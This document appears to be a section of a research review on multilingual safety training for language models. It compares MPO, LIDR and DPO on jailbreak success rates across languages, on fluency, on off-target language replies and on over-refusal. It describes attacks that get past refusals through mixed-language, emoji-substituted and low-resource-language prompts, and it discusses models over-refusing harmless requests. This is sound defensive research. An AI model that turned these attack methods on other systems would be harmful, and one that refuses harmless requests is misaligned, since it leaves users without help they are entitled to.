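
In the low-resource languages, training on English alone worked worse than training on all 12 languages for the 70B model, but better for the 8B model. The 70B model's rate in those languages was 9.1% after English-only training, more than ten times its rate after training on all 12. Some of that difference may come from the amount of data, since the English run had only a twelfth as many pairs.

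In the published results, the balanced 12-language mixture gave the highest average attack success rate of the four mixtures on the 8B model. However, NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the researchers work, states on the project's web page that this mixture consistently gave the lowest average rate for both models. In these results, the broader conclusion that English-only training is insufficient holds for the 70B model but not for the 8B model. The 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language after English-only training, though, so some of its refusals were probably in English.

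The single-language runs all used 2,889 pairs, so the amount of data can't explain differences between them. In seven of the 11 other languages, the 8B model was safer after training in English than after training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, ASR was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Transfer in the opposite direction was poor. After Latvian training, ASR in English was 35.0%.

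These models had learned to refuse before other developers removed that behavior, so DPO may have restored refusals more than it taught them. That would make transfer look easier than it is. But restoration can't fully explain the result, because English-only DPO made the altered model far safer in Latvian than the ordinary 8B model, which had an ASR of 34.6% in that language with its refusals intact.

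*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in models' internal activations. It derived refusal directions, which are patterns of activation that control whether a model refuses, from languages including English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages in which the model was at least partly safe also worked in many others, but those from languages in which it was very unsafe had no reliable effect in any language, even other unsafe ones. The similarity between two languages' directions did not reliably predict whether a direction from one would work in the other.

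Both results support using a source language in which the model is already safe. French came close to English in Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiments, so the source may not need to be English.

Similarity between languages seems to matter less. NASK emphasizes transfer between related languages, and training on Polish brought Czech down to 5.6%, while training on Portuguese brought Spanish down to 2.1%. But training on Latvian, a close relative of Lithuanian, left Lithuanian at 18.0%, while training on French, a much more distant language, brought it down to 6.1%. All 12 languages are European and written in the Latin alphabet, and even Latvian has far more text online than most of the world's languages, so transfer from English to Swahili or Amharic could be much weaker.

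### Prompts that mix languages or use emoji

Zhao and colleagues trained on seven languages, so a CSRT prompt that mixes ten contains at least three that were absent from training. Such a prompt can be unfamiliar to the model even if the other seven were all in training.

MPO had the lowest ASR on CSRT for all three models, and cut Llama's from 18.1% to 1.6%. But CSRT prompts mix languages, so this doesn't show how MPO would do on a prompt written entirely in an unseen language. A mixed prompt usually contains some words from languages the model handles well, and a few of those may be enough for it to recognize the harm. Untrained Llama failed much less often on CSRT than on MultiJail. The methods also rank differently on the two tests. IPO came second to MPO on CSRT but averaged 19.1% on MultiJail, worse than DPO, ORPO and KTO.

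*LASA* also tested prompts in which emoji replace part of a harmful request. When the emoji closely matched the original words, ASR was 29% without training, 10% after MPO, 7% after KTO, 4% after supervised fine-tuning and 3% after ORPO. When the emoji only hinted at the request, ASR was 33% without training, 21% after MPO, 15% after KTO, 10% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after ORPO. MPO had the highest ASR of the four methods on both kinds of prompt, so its advantage on CSRT doesn't extend to every unusual way of writing a request, at least when training covers only three languages.

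### LIDR outside its training languages

LIDR has no safety results in held-out languages, but Yang and colleagues measured its effect on general ability in several. After training Llama-3-8B-Instruct in five European languages, they tested how well it followed instructions in Chinese, using GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers from successive versions. The first-round model beat the original by 32 percentage points (wins minus losses), and the second-round model beat the first by 22. On MT-Bench, the Chinese score rose from 5.64 to 6.22 over the two rounds. The score of Qwen2-7B, already strong in Chinese, rose only from 8.39 to 8.54.

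The gains in arithmetic were larger. Before training, Llama solved an average of about 32% of grade-school problems in Japanese, Swahili, Thai, Chinese and Bengali, none of which were in the training data. LIDR raised this average by 16.2 points, compared with an 11.6-point gain in the training languages. Training the model only to copy its own translated English answers added 4.9 points in the held-out languages and slightly lowered accuracy in Bengali. The dispreferred answers therefore seem to matter for transfer, as they did for LIDR's gains in English.

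Some of the transfer was probably the model learning to answer in the language of the question. Llama originally answered 34% of the Chinese math problems and 28% of the Japanese ones in another language. Yang and colleagues report that this became less common for Japanese after the first round of instruction training, even though no training pair was in Japanese.

None of these results are evidence about safety. The training pairs contained everyday instructions and math problems, and a model can get better at arithmetic in Swahili or at replying in Japanese without refusing any more harmful requests.

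## Effects on fluency and general usefulness

Safety training can make a model less useful in the same languages in which it makes the model safer. Studies often report the damage as a single loss of "utility", but a model can lose four different things:

- Fluency, meaning how natural and grammatical its text is.
- The habit of answering in the right language. An off-target response is an answer in a different language from the one the user wrote in or asked for.
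- General ability, such as knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.
- Willingness to answer harmless requests. Researchers call the failure to do so over-refusal.

The table shows which of these the main studies measured after training.

| Study | Fluency | Right language | General ability | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (MPO) | Not separately | No | Yes | No |
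| Yang and colleagues (LIDR) | Not separately | Yes, on math problems | Yes | No |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues (DPO) | Yes, with a model as judge | Yes, on harmful prompts | Yes | No |

None of the three had native speakers rate the trained models' answers.

### MPO's effect on general ability

Zhao and colleagues used MT-Bench, M-MMLU and MGSM. GPT-4o judged the MT-Bench answers. M-MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MGSM has 250 grade-school math problems in each language. The table gives the change in each score after MPO, in points for MT-Bench and percentage points for the other two.

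| Test | Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Llama-3.1 | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.38 | +0.22 | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| MT-Bench | Gemma-2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.23 | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.28 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| M-MMLU | Llama-3.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
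| M-MMLU | Gemma-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| M-MMLU | Qwen2.5 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| MGSM | Llama-3.1 | 0.0 | +1.2 | – | – | – | −0.4 | +12.8 |
| MGSM | Gemma-2 | +0.8 | +2.8 | – | – | – | +4.0 | −1.2 |
| MGSM | Qwen2.5 | +1.2 | +0.8 | – | – | – | −0.8 | +0.4 |

Most of the changes are small, and the average MT-Bench score rose slightly on all three models. The clearest loss is on M-MMLU, a knowledge test, where Llama's score fell from 40.6% to 38.7% in Swahili and from 41.4% to 40.1% in Bengali, the two low-resource languages. The test has about 14,000 questions per language, so the Swahili drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Llama lost about an eighth of its Swahili margin over guessing.

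All nine alternative methods also lowered Llama's Swahili score, by 0.1 to 2.4 points, but only DPO lowered it more than MPO did. On the other two models, the alternatives' scores for individual languages appear under the wrong headings (as labeled, they would make Gemma better at Japanese than at English), so only their averages are usable. These range from 58.1% to 58.9% on Gemma and from 53.6% to 53.9% on Qwen. MPO averaged 58.4% and 53.8%, about the same as the others.

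Llama's gain in Swahili math is much larger than its loss of knowledge. Llama solved 134 of the 250 problems after MPO, up from 102. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced similar gains. The training data consisted of harmful prompts, with no math lessons, so training probably changed how the model writes out its answers more than how well it calculates. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the gain.

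#### A hidden cost of some alternatives

ORPO was often the closest to MPO on safety, but it lowered Gemma's math score from 66.0% to 49.6% in Bengali and from 75.2% to 65.2% in Swahili. Supervised fine-tuning and CPO caused similar drops, lowering the Bengali score to 43.6% and 46.0%, respectively. None of the other methods, including MPO, lowered the Bengali score by more than half a percentage point.

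The three damaging methods all directly raise the probability of the preferred text, which in Bengali meant short, machine-translated refusals. Training a model to reproduce such text could plausibly make it worse at writing long solutions. LIDR also has a likelihood term, but its preferred answers are full solutions, and math scores rose. The pattern didn't fully hold on Qwen, where ORPO lowered the Bengali score from 35.2% to 24.0% but supervised fine-tuning and CPO had almost no effect.

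Zhao and colleagues write that existing preference methods preserve ability about as well as MPO does. Gemma's math results contradict this for ORPO and CPO, and they make MPO look better than the safety results alone do. The problem did not show up on M-MMLU, where the three methods that damaged Gemma's Bengali math had the three highest averages.

### What the retention term buys

Zhao and colleagues removed the retention term, which keeps the model's internal states for English prompts close to their original values. Without it, Llama's average MT-Bench score fell from 5.25 to 4.86, while the reported attack success rate on MultiJail improved from 6.0% to 4.9%.

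| Language | MT-Bench, untrained | MT-Bench, MPO | MT-Bench, no retention | ASR, MPO | ASR, no retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.31 | 7.25 | 7.19 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 5.38 | 5.32 | 5.09 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Japanese | 4.88 | 5.26 | 4.41 | – | – |
| Korean | 5.22 | 5.44 | 5.27 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Arabic | 5.43 | 5.38 | 4.79 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 3.98 | 4.11 | 3.46 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
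| Swahili | 3.98 | 4.01 | 3.79 | 10.8 | 13.3 |

Reaching the target trades off against preserving the model's other behavior, because the parameters that control refusal in Korean also affect other responses. Without the retention term, training can make whatever changes widen the reward gaps fastest, including ones that spoil ordinary answers. The term penalizes some of those changes, so training widens the gaps more slowly. Large constant targets had a similar effect to removing the term.

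The loss of usefulness is better established than the gain in safety. Across the six languages, the model failed on 92 of 1,890 prompts without the term and 104 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce, and it did worse in Swahili. The MT-Bench score fell by 0.39, more than the spread among the nine alternative methods. Keeping the term therefore seems clearly worthwhile.

Oddly, a term computed only on English prompts mostly protects other languages. Without it, English lost 0.06 points, while Japanese lost 0.85 and Bengali 0.65. This may be because the languages share much of the model's internal processing, so holding the English states in place also limits changes in the others. The model's English may also be robust enough to withstand changes that damage its weaker languages.

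Over-refusal could also explain some of the drop. MT-Bench questions are harmless, and a model that declines one will get a low score. MT-Bench gives each answer a single score, so it doesn't distinguish a refusal from a bad answer.

### What the safety scores hide

The MultiJail procedure translates each answer into English before judging it. Translation can hide both awkward wording and a switch to English, so MPO's attack success rate of 12.4% in Bengali doesn't show whether the refusals were in natural Bengali, awkward Bengali or English.

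MT-Bench should detect some loss of fluency, because the judge scores ordinary answers without first translating them. But GPT-4o is the only judge, and it also translated the Swahili and Bengali questions from English, though people proofread those translations. Professional translators translated the M-MMLU questions, and people also translated the MGSM problems, so the wording of the questions is probably good. No one did a comparable check on the models' answers. M-MMLU doesn't require the model to write a sentence, and an MGSM answer can be correct even if its explanation is awkward.

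### Answering in the user's language

Yang and colleagues used a language-detection program to count how often a model answered MGSM math problems in a language other than the one they were written in. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did this for 7.6% of the Russian problems, 1.6% of the German and French ones, and 1.2% of the Spanish ones. One round of LIDR lowered the rate to 0.4% in Russian and to zero in the other three languages.

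These rates probably understate the problem in everyday use, because the prompts told the model which language to use. Better language choice can't explain most of LIDR's gains in math. Accuracy in Spanish rose by 18.4 points over two rounds, although only 1.2% of the original answers were in the wrong language.

Off-target responses were far more common in the languages that LIDR did not train on. Yang and colleagues also trained Llama only to copy its own translated English answers, in the same five training languages. The off-target rate then fell from 34% to 12% in Chinese, from 28% to 2% in Japanese, from 20% to 3% in Swahili and from 12% to 0.4% in Thai. Training a model to answer in the user's language can therefore carry over to new languages even without ranked answers. This run improved math much less than LIDR did, so LIDR's math gains came only partly from answering in the right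 language.

#### Safety training can make it worse

Safety training had the opposite effect when Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to restore refusals in Llama models. The table gives the percentage of the 8B model's answers that were in the user's language on RefusEU, their test set of 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The averages are calculated from the published figures for individual languages, and some differ slightly from the averages in the paper.

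| Training languages | Six high-resource languages | Six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 84.4 |
| All 12 | 66.7 | 70.3 |
| Six high-resource | 92.4 | 69.3 |
| English only | 87.2 | 49.1 |
| All except English | 76.3 | 63.9 |

After training on English alone, the model answered 23% of Slovak prompts in Slovak and 41% of Czech prompts in Czech. Training on preference pairs in a language didn't reliably make the model answer in that language. When it was trained on all 12 languages, including French, the share of French prompts it answered in French fell from 98% to 22%. When it was trained only on German, it answered 17% of German prompts in German.

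The 70B model had almost no such problem. It answered in the right language at least 86% of the time in every run, and nearly 100% of the time in most. The ordinary 8B model, with its refusals intact, did so 99.8% of the time. Removing the refusals had already lowered this rate before DPO began, so MPO might do less damage to an ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues could have checked this by running a language detector on the answers they already had.

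These results also affect which languages look like good sources of safety training. Training the 8B model on French gave an average ASR of 3.5% in the six low-resource languages, but only 16% of its answers there were in the user's language. Training on Italian gave a worse ASR of 14.5%, with 83% of answers in the user's language. Some of the apparent transfer from French may therefore come from the model switching out of the user's language, in which it was less safe. However, switching languages doesn't guarantee safety. After training on Lithuanian, the model rarely answered prompts in the other low-resource languages in the same language, and its average ASR on them was still about 16%.

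GPT-OSS-20B is an extreme case. It had an ASR below 2% in all 12 languages, but it nearly always refused in English with the same short sentence. Only about 1% of its answers to German prompts were in German. The model would score very well on a safety test, even though a user who reads no English would get no explanation.

Knowledge tests can fail to detect this damage. On Global MMLU, another multilingual version of the MMLU questions, the 8B model's average was 52.4% before DPO and between 52.0% and 52.4% after. MPO's steady M-MMLU scores are therefore not evidence that it keeps models answering in the right language.

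#### Training directly against language confusion

Developers can also use preference optimization to train a model to answer in the desired language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used ORPO on pairs in which the dispreferred answer mixed in or switched to an unwanted language. This training reduced language confusion without a significant loss on a Korean test of general knowledge, history and vocabulary.

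*TLPO* (2026) found that DPO and ORPO were less effective against language confusion than supervised fine-tuning, which raised the share of responses that passed the paper's language check to 99.1%. But supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in accuracy on other tasks. The paper's own method, which corrects individual tokens instead of whole answers, reached 99.2% with accuracy close to the original model's.

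A similar correction might work for safety training. The data could include pairs that rank a Swahili refusal above an English one for a Swahili prompt. MPO's pairs contrast a refusal with an unsafe answer in the same language, so they don't directly discourage refusing in English. However, a weaker model may become less safe when it has to stay in the user's language, as NASK warns for the 8B model.

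### Fluency and translated-sounding text

Both MPO and LIDR train models on translations, which often have a recognizable style that researchers call translationese. The text may be grammatical but still follow English word order and phrasing, and a model can learn this style.

Yang and colleagues discuss this risk mainly as a threat to fair testing. Many multilingual tests are translated from English, so a model trained on translated text could score well by matching their style. They argue that this is less of a concern because the model's own translations differ from the machine translations used to build the tests, and because earlier studies found that language models translate more naturally than older systems do.

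Neither reason shows that the trained models write naturally. GPT-4's instructions for checking LIDR's premise called for fluent text, but its instructions for comparing models after training did not mention fluency. GPT-4 may still have considered it, but we can't tell from the win rates how much fluency changed.

LIDR's other results show no loss of ability. Over two rounds, Llama's MT-Bench scores rose from 5.86 to 7.37 in Russian, from 6.36 to 7.62 in German and from 8.20 to 8.30 in English. Its averages on multilingual tests of knowledge, common sense, science and truthfulness also rose slightly, but every gain was smaller than the standard error. These tests are multiple-choice, like M-MMLU, and Yang and colleagues are right that they show no significant degradation.

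Krasnodębska and colleagues gave their models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had the model gpt-oss-120B score each answer from 1 to 5, separately for fluency and correctness. They report that safety training reduced the 8B model's scores on both measures more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. On the 70B model, most runs improved fluency but lowered correctness. A single quality score might not reveal these opposite changes.

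The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because several columns are identical in the published fluency and correctness tables. One of the duplicated columns covers the 8B model trained without English, so the paper's claim that leaving out English harms fluency in high-resource languages needs checking.

For low-resource languages, translating each task into English, having the 8B model answer in English, and translating the answer back gave better fluency and correctness than having the model answer directly. This was true even of the ordinary Llama model, but the method didn't help the 70B model. A small model may therefore produce better text by using English as an intermediate step than by writing directly in a language it handles poorly.

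### Refusing harmless requests

MPO could plausibly cause over-refusal, because its training prompts are all harmful and the preferred answer is always a refusal. The training data has no examples of helping with a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

MPO's scores on MT-Bench and MGSM held up, which rules out the worst outcome, a model that refuses most requests. But those tests contain few harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, which a cautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake. ASR could fall because the model recognizes harm better or because it refuses anything suspicious more often, and Zhao and colleagues' tests can't distinguish between the two.

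English results can't settle the question for other languages either. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) built a multilingual set of harmless prompts called MORBench and found that refusal rates differed widely between languages and models. Llama-2 models, for example, generally refused more of these prompts in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. The paper suggests that models become more conservative in languages where their safety training is weak or has little data. If so, a model can give too many harmful answers and too many needless refusals in the same language, and pushing it toward refusal would fix only the first problem.

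Safety training doesn't have to increase over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models on harmless requests written as close counterparts of harmful ones, before and after multilingual safety training on template-based data. In English, Apertus's rate of refusing these requests on safety grounds fell from 20.8% to 6.2%, while the rate barely changed for Olmo (10.3% to 10.1%) and Llama (6.4% to 5.8%). Running the same kind of test on MPO in each of its target languages would show to what extent its lower ASR comes with more refusals of harmless requests.

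## Whether English behavior is the right standard

Using English as the anchor assumes that a model should behave in other languages as it does in English. Zhao and colleagues defend this on ethical grounds, describing safety guidelines as universal principles that users in every linguistic and cultural region must follow, and citing the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. In their view, making a model's behavior in Swahili more like its behavior in English applies the same rules more consistently and doesn't impose one culture's ethics on Swahili speakers. They leave the question of how to respect different cultural norms to future work. The assumption remains common, and Qin and colleagues also chose English as the language from which their 2026 method transfers safety to other languages.

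The case for using English behavior as the standard depends on people everywhere agreeing with the product's usage policy, and on the policy covering the harms people face everywhere. The policy binds every user, but that doesn't show that either condition holds.

### Harms condemned almost everywhere

Agreement between languages is the easier part to defend. Hardly any society wants a chatbot to help with fraud, torture or bomb-making. If a model refuses such a request in English but answers it in Korean, the Korean answer is a failure of the model rather than a reflection of a Korean norm.

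In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 975 norms that they class as universal, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 that belong to particular cultures, such as not standing chopsticks upright in rice. About two-thirds of the universal norms came from existing safety and ethics benchmarks, and all three of a norm's reviewers agreed on 93% of the universal set. This suggests that much of what safety tests cover is shared across cultures. However, the researchers looked for clear cases and dropped any candidate that fewer than two of the three reviewers confirmed, leaving 76.5% of the original candidates, so the collection is little help with disputed norms.

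Treating too many norms as local is also a mistake. When models classified the norms one at a time, GPT-4.1 labeled 70% of the universal norms as specific to a culture, while no model labeled more than 8% of the specific norms as universal. When the researchers asked about one country at a time, the main error reversed, and some models tied about a third of the specific norms to a country other than the source. Some of those answers may be right, since neighboring countries share customs.

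### Harms that translated data leaves out

Coverage is the weaker part of the case. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. People recognize a global harm in any context, while a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group that the Philippine education system has left out, and a reader who doesn't know this could miss how harmful the question is.

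The writers labeled 34% of the 7,419 prompts as local. The share was 49% in Filipino, 19% in Arabic and 42% in English, so English has many local harms too. The writers chose what to write, so local harms may be more or less common in real use.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, using global prompts, local prompts or both. Before training, about 36% of its answers to global prompts and 26% of those to local prompts were harmful. The table gives the percentages after training.

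| Test prompts | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |
| Local | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

Training on global harms alone removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts. This is encouraging for methods like MPO, which train on English prompts and their translations. Training on local prompts worked better, even against global harms, although its advantage shrank to less than two points with supervised fine-tuning alone.

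GPT-4 judged these answers and may have missed many harmful ones. On a sample of answers from the model trained on both kinds of harm, GPT-4 rated 14.4% as harmful, while native speakers rated 30.5% as harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high, at about 80%, but an error of that size could hide a large difference between global and local harms. The model was also trained on prompts in all six test languages, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from English.

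The review by Lemofouet and colleagues concludes that translated English benchmarks fail to represent culturally rooted harms. It cites a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, writing in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The same model had almost no safety gap between languages on translated HarmBench and WildGuardMix prompts. The Hausa study gives examples but no failure rate. Still, it shows how a model can do very well on translated tests and give dangerous advice about something the tests don't cover.

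Safety filters, which check prompts or answers separately from the chatbot, have a similar problem. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that specialized filters did worse in African languages than general-purpose models, because they blocked harmless requests or missed harm as language and culture varied. Lemofouet and colleagues report that a filter trained on culturally adapted data in nine languages did better on non-English tests than filters trained on translated English data.

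### Translated and localized prompts inside the model

A model may answer a harmful Swahili prompt because the harm is specific to Swahili-speaking regions, or because its refusals transfer poorly to Swahili for any kind of harm. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that English-only training didn't ensure safety in other languages even for the same categories of harm, so local harms can't be the whole explanation.

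*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* tried to separate the two causes. Its data set, LoDNA, starts from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then rewrote each literal translation to fit local life and ways of speaking, keeping its harmful intent.

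The study took four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded their internal activations at the last token of each prompt. For English, it subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a refusal direction $r^{\text{en}}$. It calculated the same difference, $r^t$, in each African language and measured how much of the English direction was present:

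$$\text{retained share} = 100 \times \frac{r^{\text{en}} \cdot r^{t}}{r^{\text{en}} \cdot r^{\text{en}}}$$

A share of 100 means harmful prompts move the activations as far along the English direction as they do in English. A share of zero means no movement along it, and a negative share means movement in the opposite direction. The table gives the share for a middle layer in three of the models, first for literal translations and then for localized prompts.

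| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7, 2.4 | 5.8, 4.9 | 8.6, 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6, −2.9 | −1.6, −3.7 | 1.0, −2.2 |
| Amharic | 2.1, 1.9 | −7.4, −7.6 | −1.2, 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4, −7.7 | 27.3, 27.7 | −1.1, −2.3 |

Every share is below 10% except the one for Swahili on Llama. Localizing the prompts lowered the share in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three points. By this measure, changing the language matters far more than changing the cultural setting, so closing the gap on plain translations would be worthwhile, as MPO's designers assume.

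LoDNA can't show whether that would be enough. Most of its localized prompts place English harms in a local setting, so they don't test harms that an English collection would never include. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models refused harmful prompts in seven African languages least often when the prompts were adapted to African settings. This suggests that the setting affects behavior more than it affects this internal measure.

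The activation evidence is also correlational, as the study acknowledges, because nobody changed the activations to see whether refusals followed. Tokenizers break Amharic into many small pieces, which may distort its activations before any safety-related processing happens. The study estimated that the models had about a 1% chance of beginning a standard refusal for both kinds of prompt. But that estimate covers only a fixed list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and its Swahili equivalent, and the comparison includes no English figure.

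A weak link to English before training doesn't rule out transfer during training. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that English safety data improved safety in other languages, including some left out of training, when the researchers updated only neurons that several languages share. Its models process images as well as text, so they may differ from the models in the LoDNA study.

### Setting targets for local pairs

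A defender of reward-gap matching can reply that the method doesn't have to use translated English harms. A developer could collect Hausa prompts about Hausa problems, write a safe and an unsafe answer to each, and train on those. Local pairs seem to help. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) found that preference pairs based on cultural feedback significantly reduced harmful outputs from several models.

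But MPO's target for each pair is the reward gap of its English version, so a developer would have to translate every Hausa pair into English. Translation is usually possible, but the English gap may be a poor target. Suppose a user asks whether a toxic local product is safe to use. The safe answer warns against it and the unsafe one recommends it. The product's name rarely appears in the model's English training text, so the English gap is only 0.3, while the Hausa gap is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 1.0, the factor in the gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = +0.4, so training narrows the Hausa gap and makes the model slightly worse at preferring the safe answer in Hausa.

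LIDR has the same weakness in a stronger form. It would prefer the answer that began in English even if the model had more information about the product in Hausa.

A constant target avoids the problem and doesn't require an English version of the pair. With a target of 1.58, the factor for the same pair is 2 × (0.5 − 1.58) = −2.16, so training widens the gap. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, this constant made Llama about as safe as the individual English targets did. A developer could also anchor to another language, as Zhao and colleagues did with Chinese for Qwen2.5, but a harm specific to Hausa speakers may be as obscure in Chinese as in English.

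So the reply works best for a version of the method that no longer uses English to set its targets. The norms come mostly from the training pairs, because someone has to choose the prompts and decide which answer is safe. The English gap determines only how strongly the model should prefer that answer. DPO on the same translated pairs would be open to the same cultural objection.

Collecting pairs by language still wouldn't match norms to people exactly. Spanish speakers live under many legal systems, and a person in Nairobi may write in English. Some rules also depend on the law. Lemofouet and colleagues, for example, describe a benchmark in 14 languages that takes its standards from regional regulations. A single training target per language can't account for which country's rules apply.

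### Whether English sets a ceiling

Training a model to copy its English behavior in other languages can make it safer in those languages than it originally was in English. After MPO, Llama-3.1's ASR on MultiJail in all five other tested languages was below the 14.6% it had in English before training.

English failures also fell, from 46 out of 315 to 7, or 2.2%. This was the lowest English failure rate of the ten methods compared on Llama, even though the targets came from the untrained model.

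Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the 100 English pairs enter the matching loss or only supply the targets. If they do enter it, then with $\beta$ at 1.0 each pair starts exactly at its target, so its loss and gradient are initially zero, and the loss pushes any later change in the English gap back toward the starting value. If they don't, only the retention term acts on English directly, and it also resists change. Either way, the improvement in English must come mainly from training on the other languages.

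The experiments with other targets support this. The table orders the runs by the average size of the target.

| Source of the target | Average target | English ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 14.6 |
| Bengali gap | 0.04 | 35.6 |
| Swahili gap | 0.05 | 20.6 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 25.1 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 10.2 |
| Arabic gap | 0.60 | 7.0 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 2.9 |
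| English gap (MPO) | 1.58 | 2.2 |
| Constant | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Llama's gaps in Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili average 0.27 before training. Every target below 0.27 made English less safe, and every target above it made English safer. The targets of 0.5, 0.60 and 1.0 are the most informative because they are well below the original English gap of 1.58. If the loss included English pairs, these targets would have narrowed the English gap, but English became safer. The simplest explanation is that the English gap moves with the gaps in the other languages because they share parameters. Zhao and colleagues could test this by training without English pairs in the matching loss and reporting the English gap afterward.

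English therefore limits the reward gap that the loss aims for, but it doesn't put the same limit on refusals.

### Whether English mistakes carry over

The same figures show that MPO didn't copy English failures one by one. After training, Llama failed on 3 Chinese questions and 6 Arabic ones. It had originally failed on 46 in English, so at least 43 of those failures did not appear in Chinese and at least 40 did not in Arabic.

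A consistent weakness in English is more likely to carry over to other languages than scattered mistakes are. If a model barely prefers the safe answer for a whole class of English prompts, the translations of those prompts all get low targets. Refusals learned from other prompts may make up for this, as they probably did in Chinese and Arabic, but that is less likely for harms unlike anything else in the training data.

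MPO is unlikely to copy English refusals of particular harmless prompts into other languages, because its training data has no harmless prompts. Adding such prompts to reduce over-refusal would create that risk. The preferred answer to a harmless question is the helpful one, so if the model wrongly favors refusing in English, its English gap is negative, for example −0.4. A Swahili gap of 0.3, which correctly favors helping, would then be above its target, and training would push the Swahili toward refusing. Dropping pairs with negative English gaps would prevent this.

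Matching English on harmful prompts also doesn't guarantee equally helpful answers to harmless ones. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large models with versions that no longer refused, and found that safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. In Chinese, safety improved by nearly the same amount as in English, but helpfulness fell more in most of the models.
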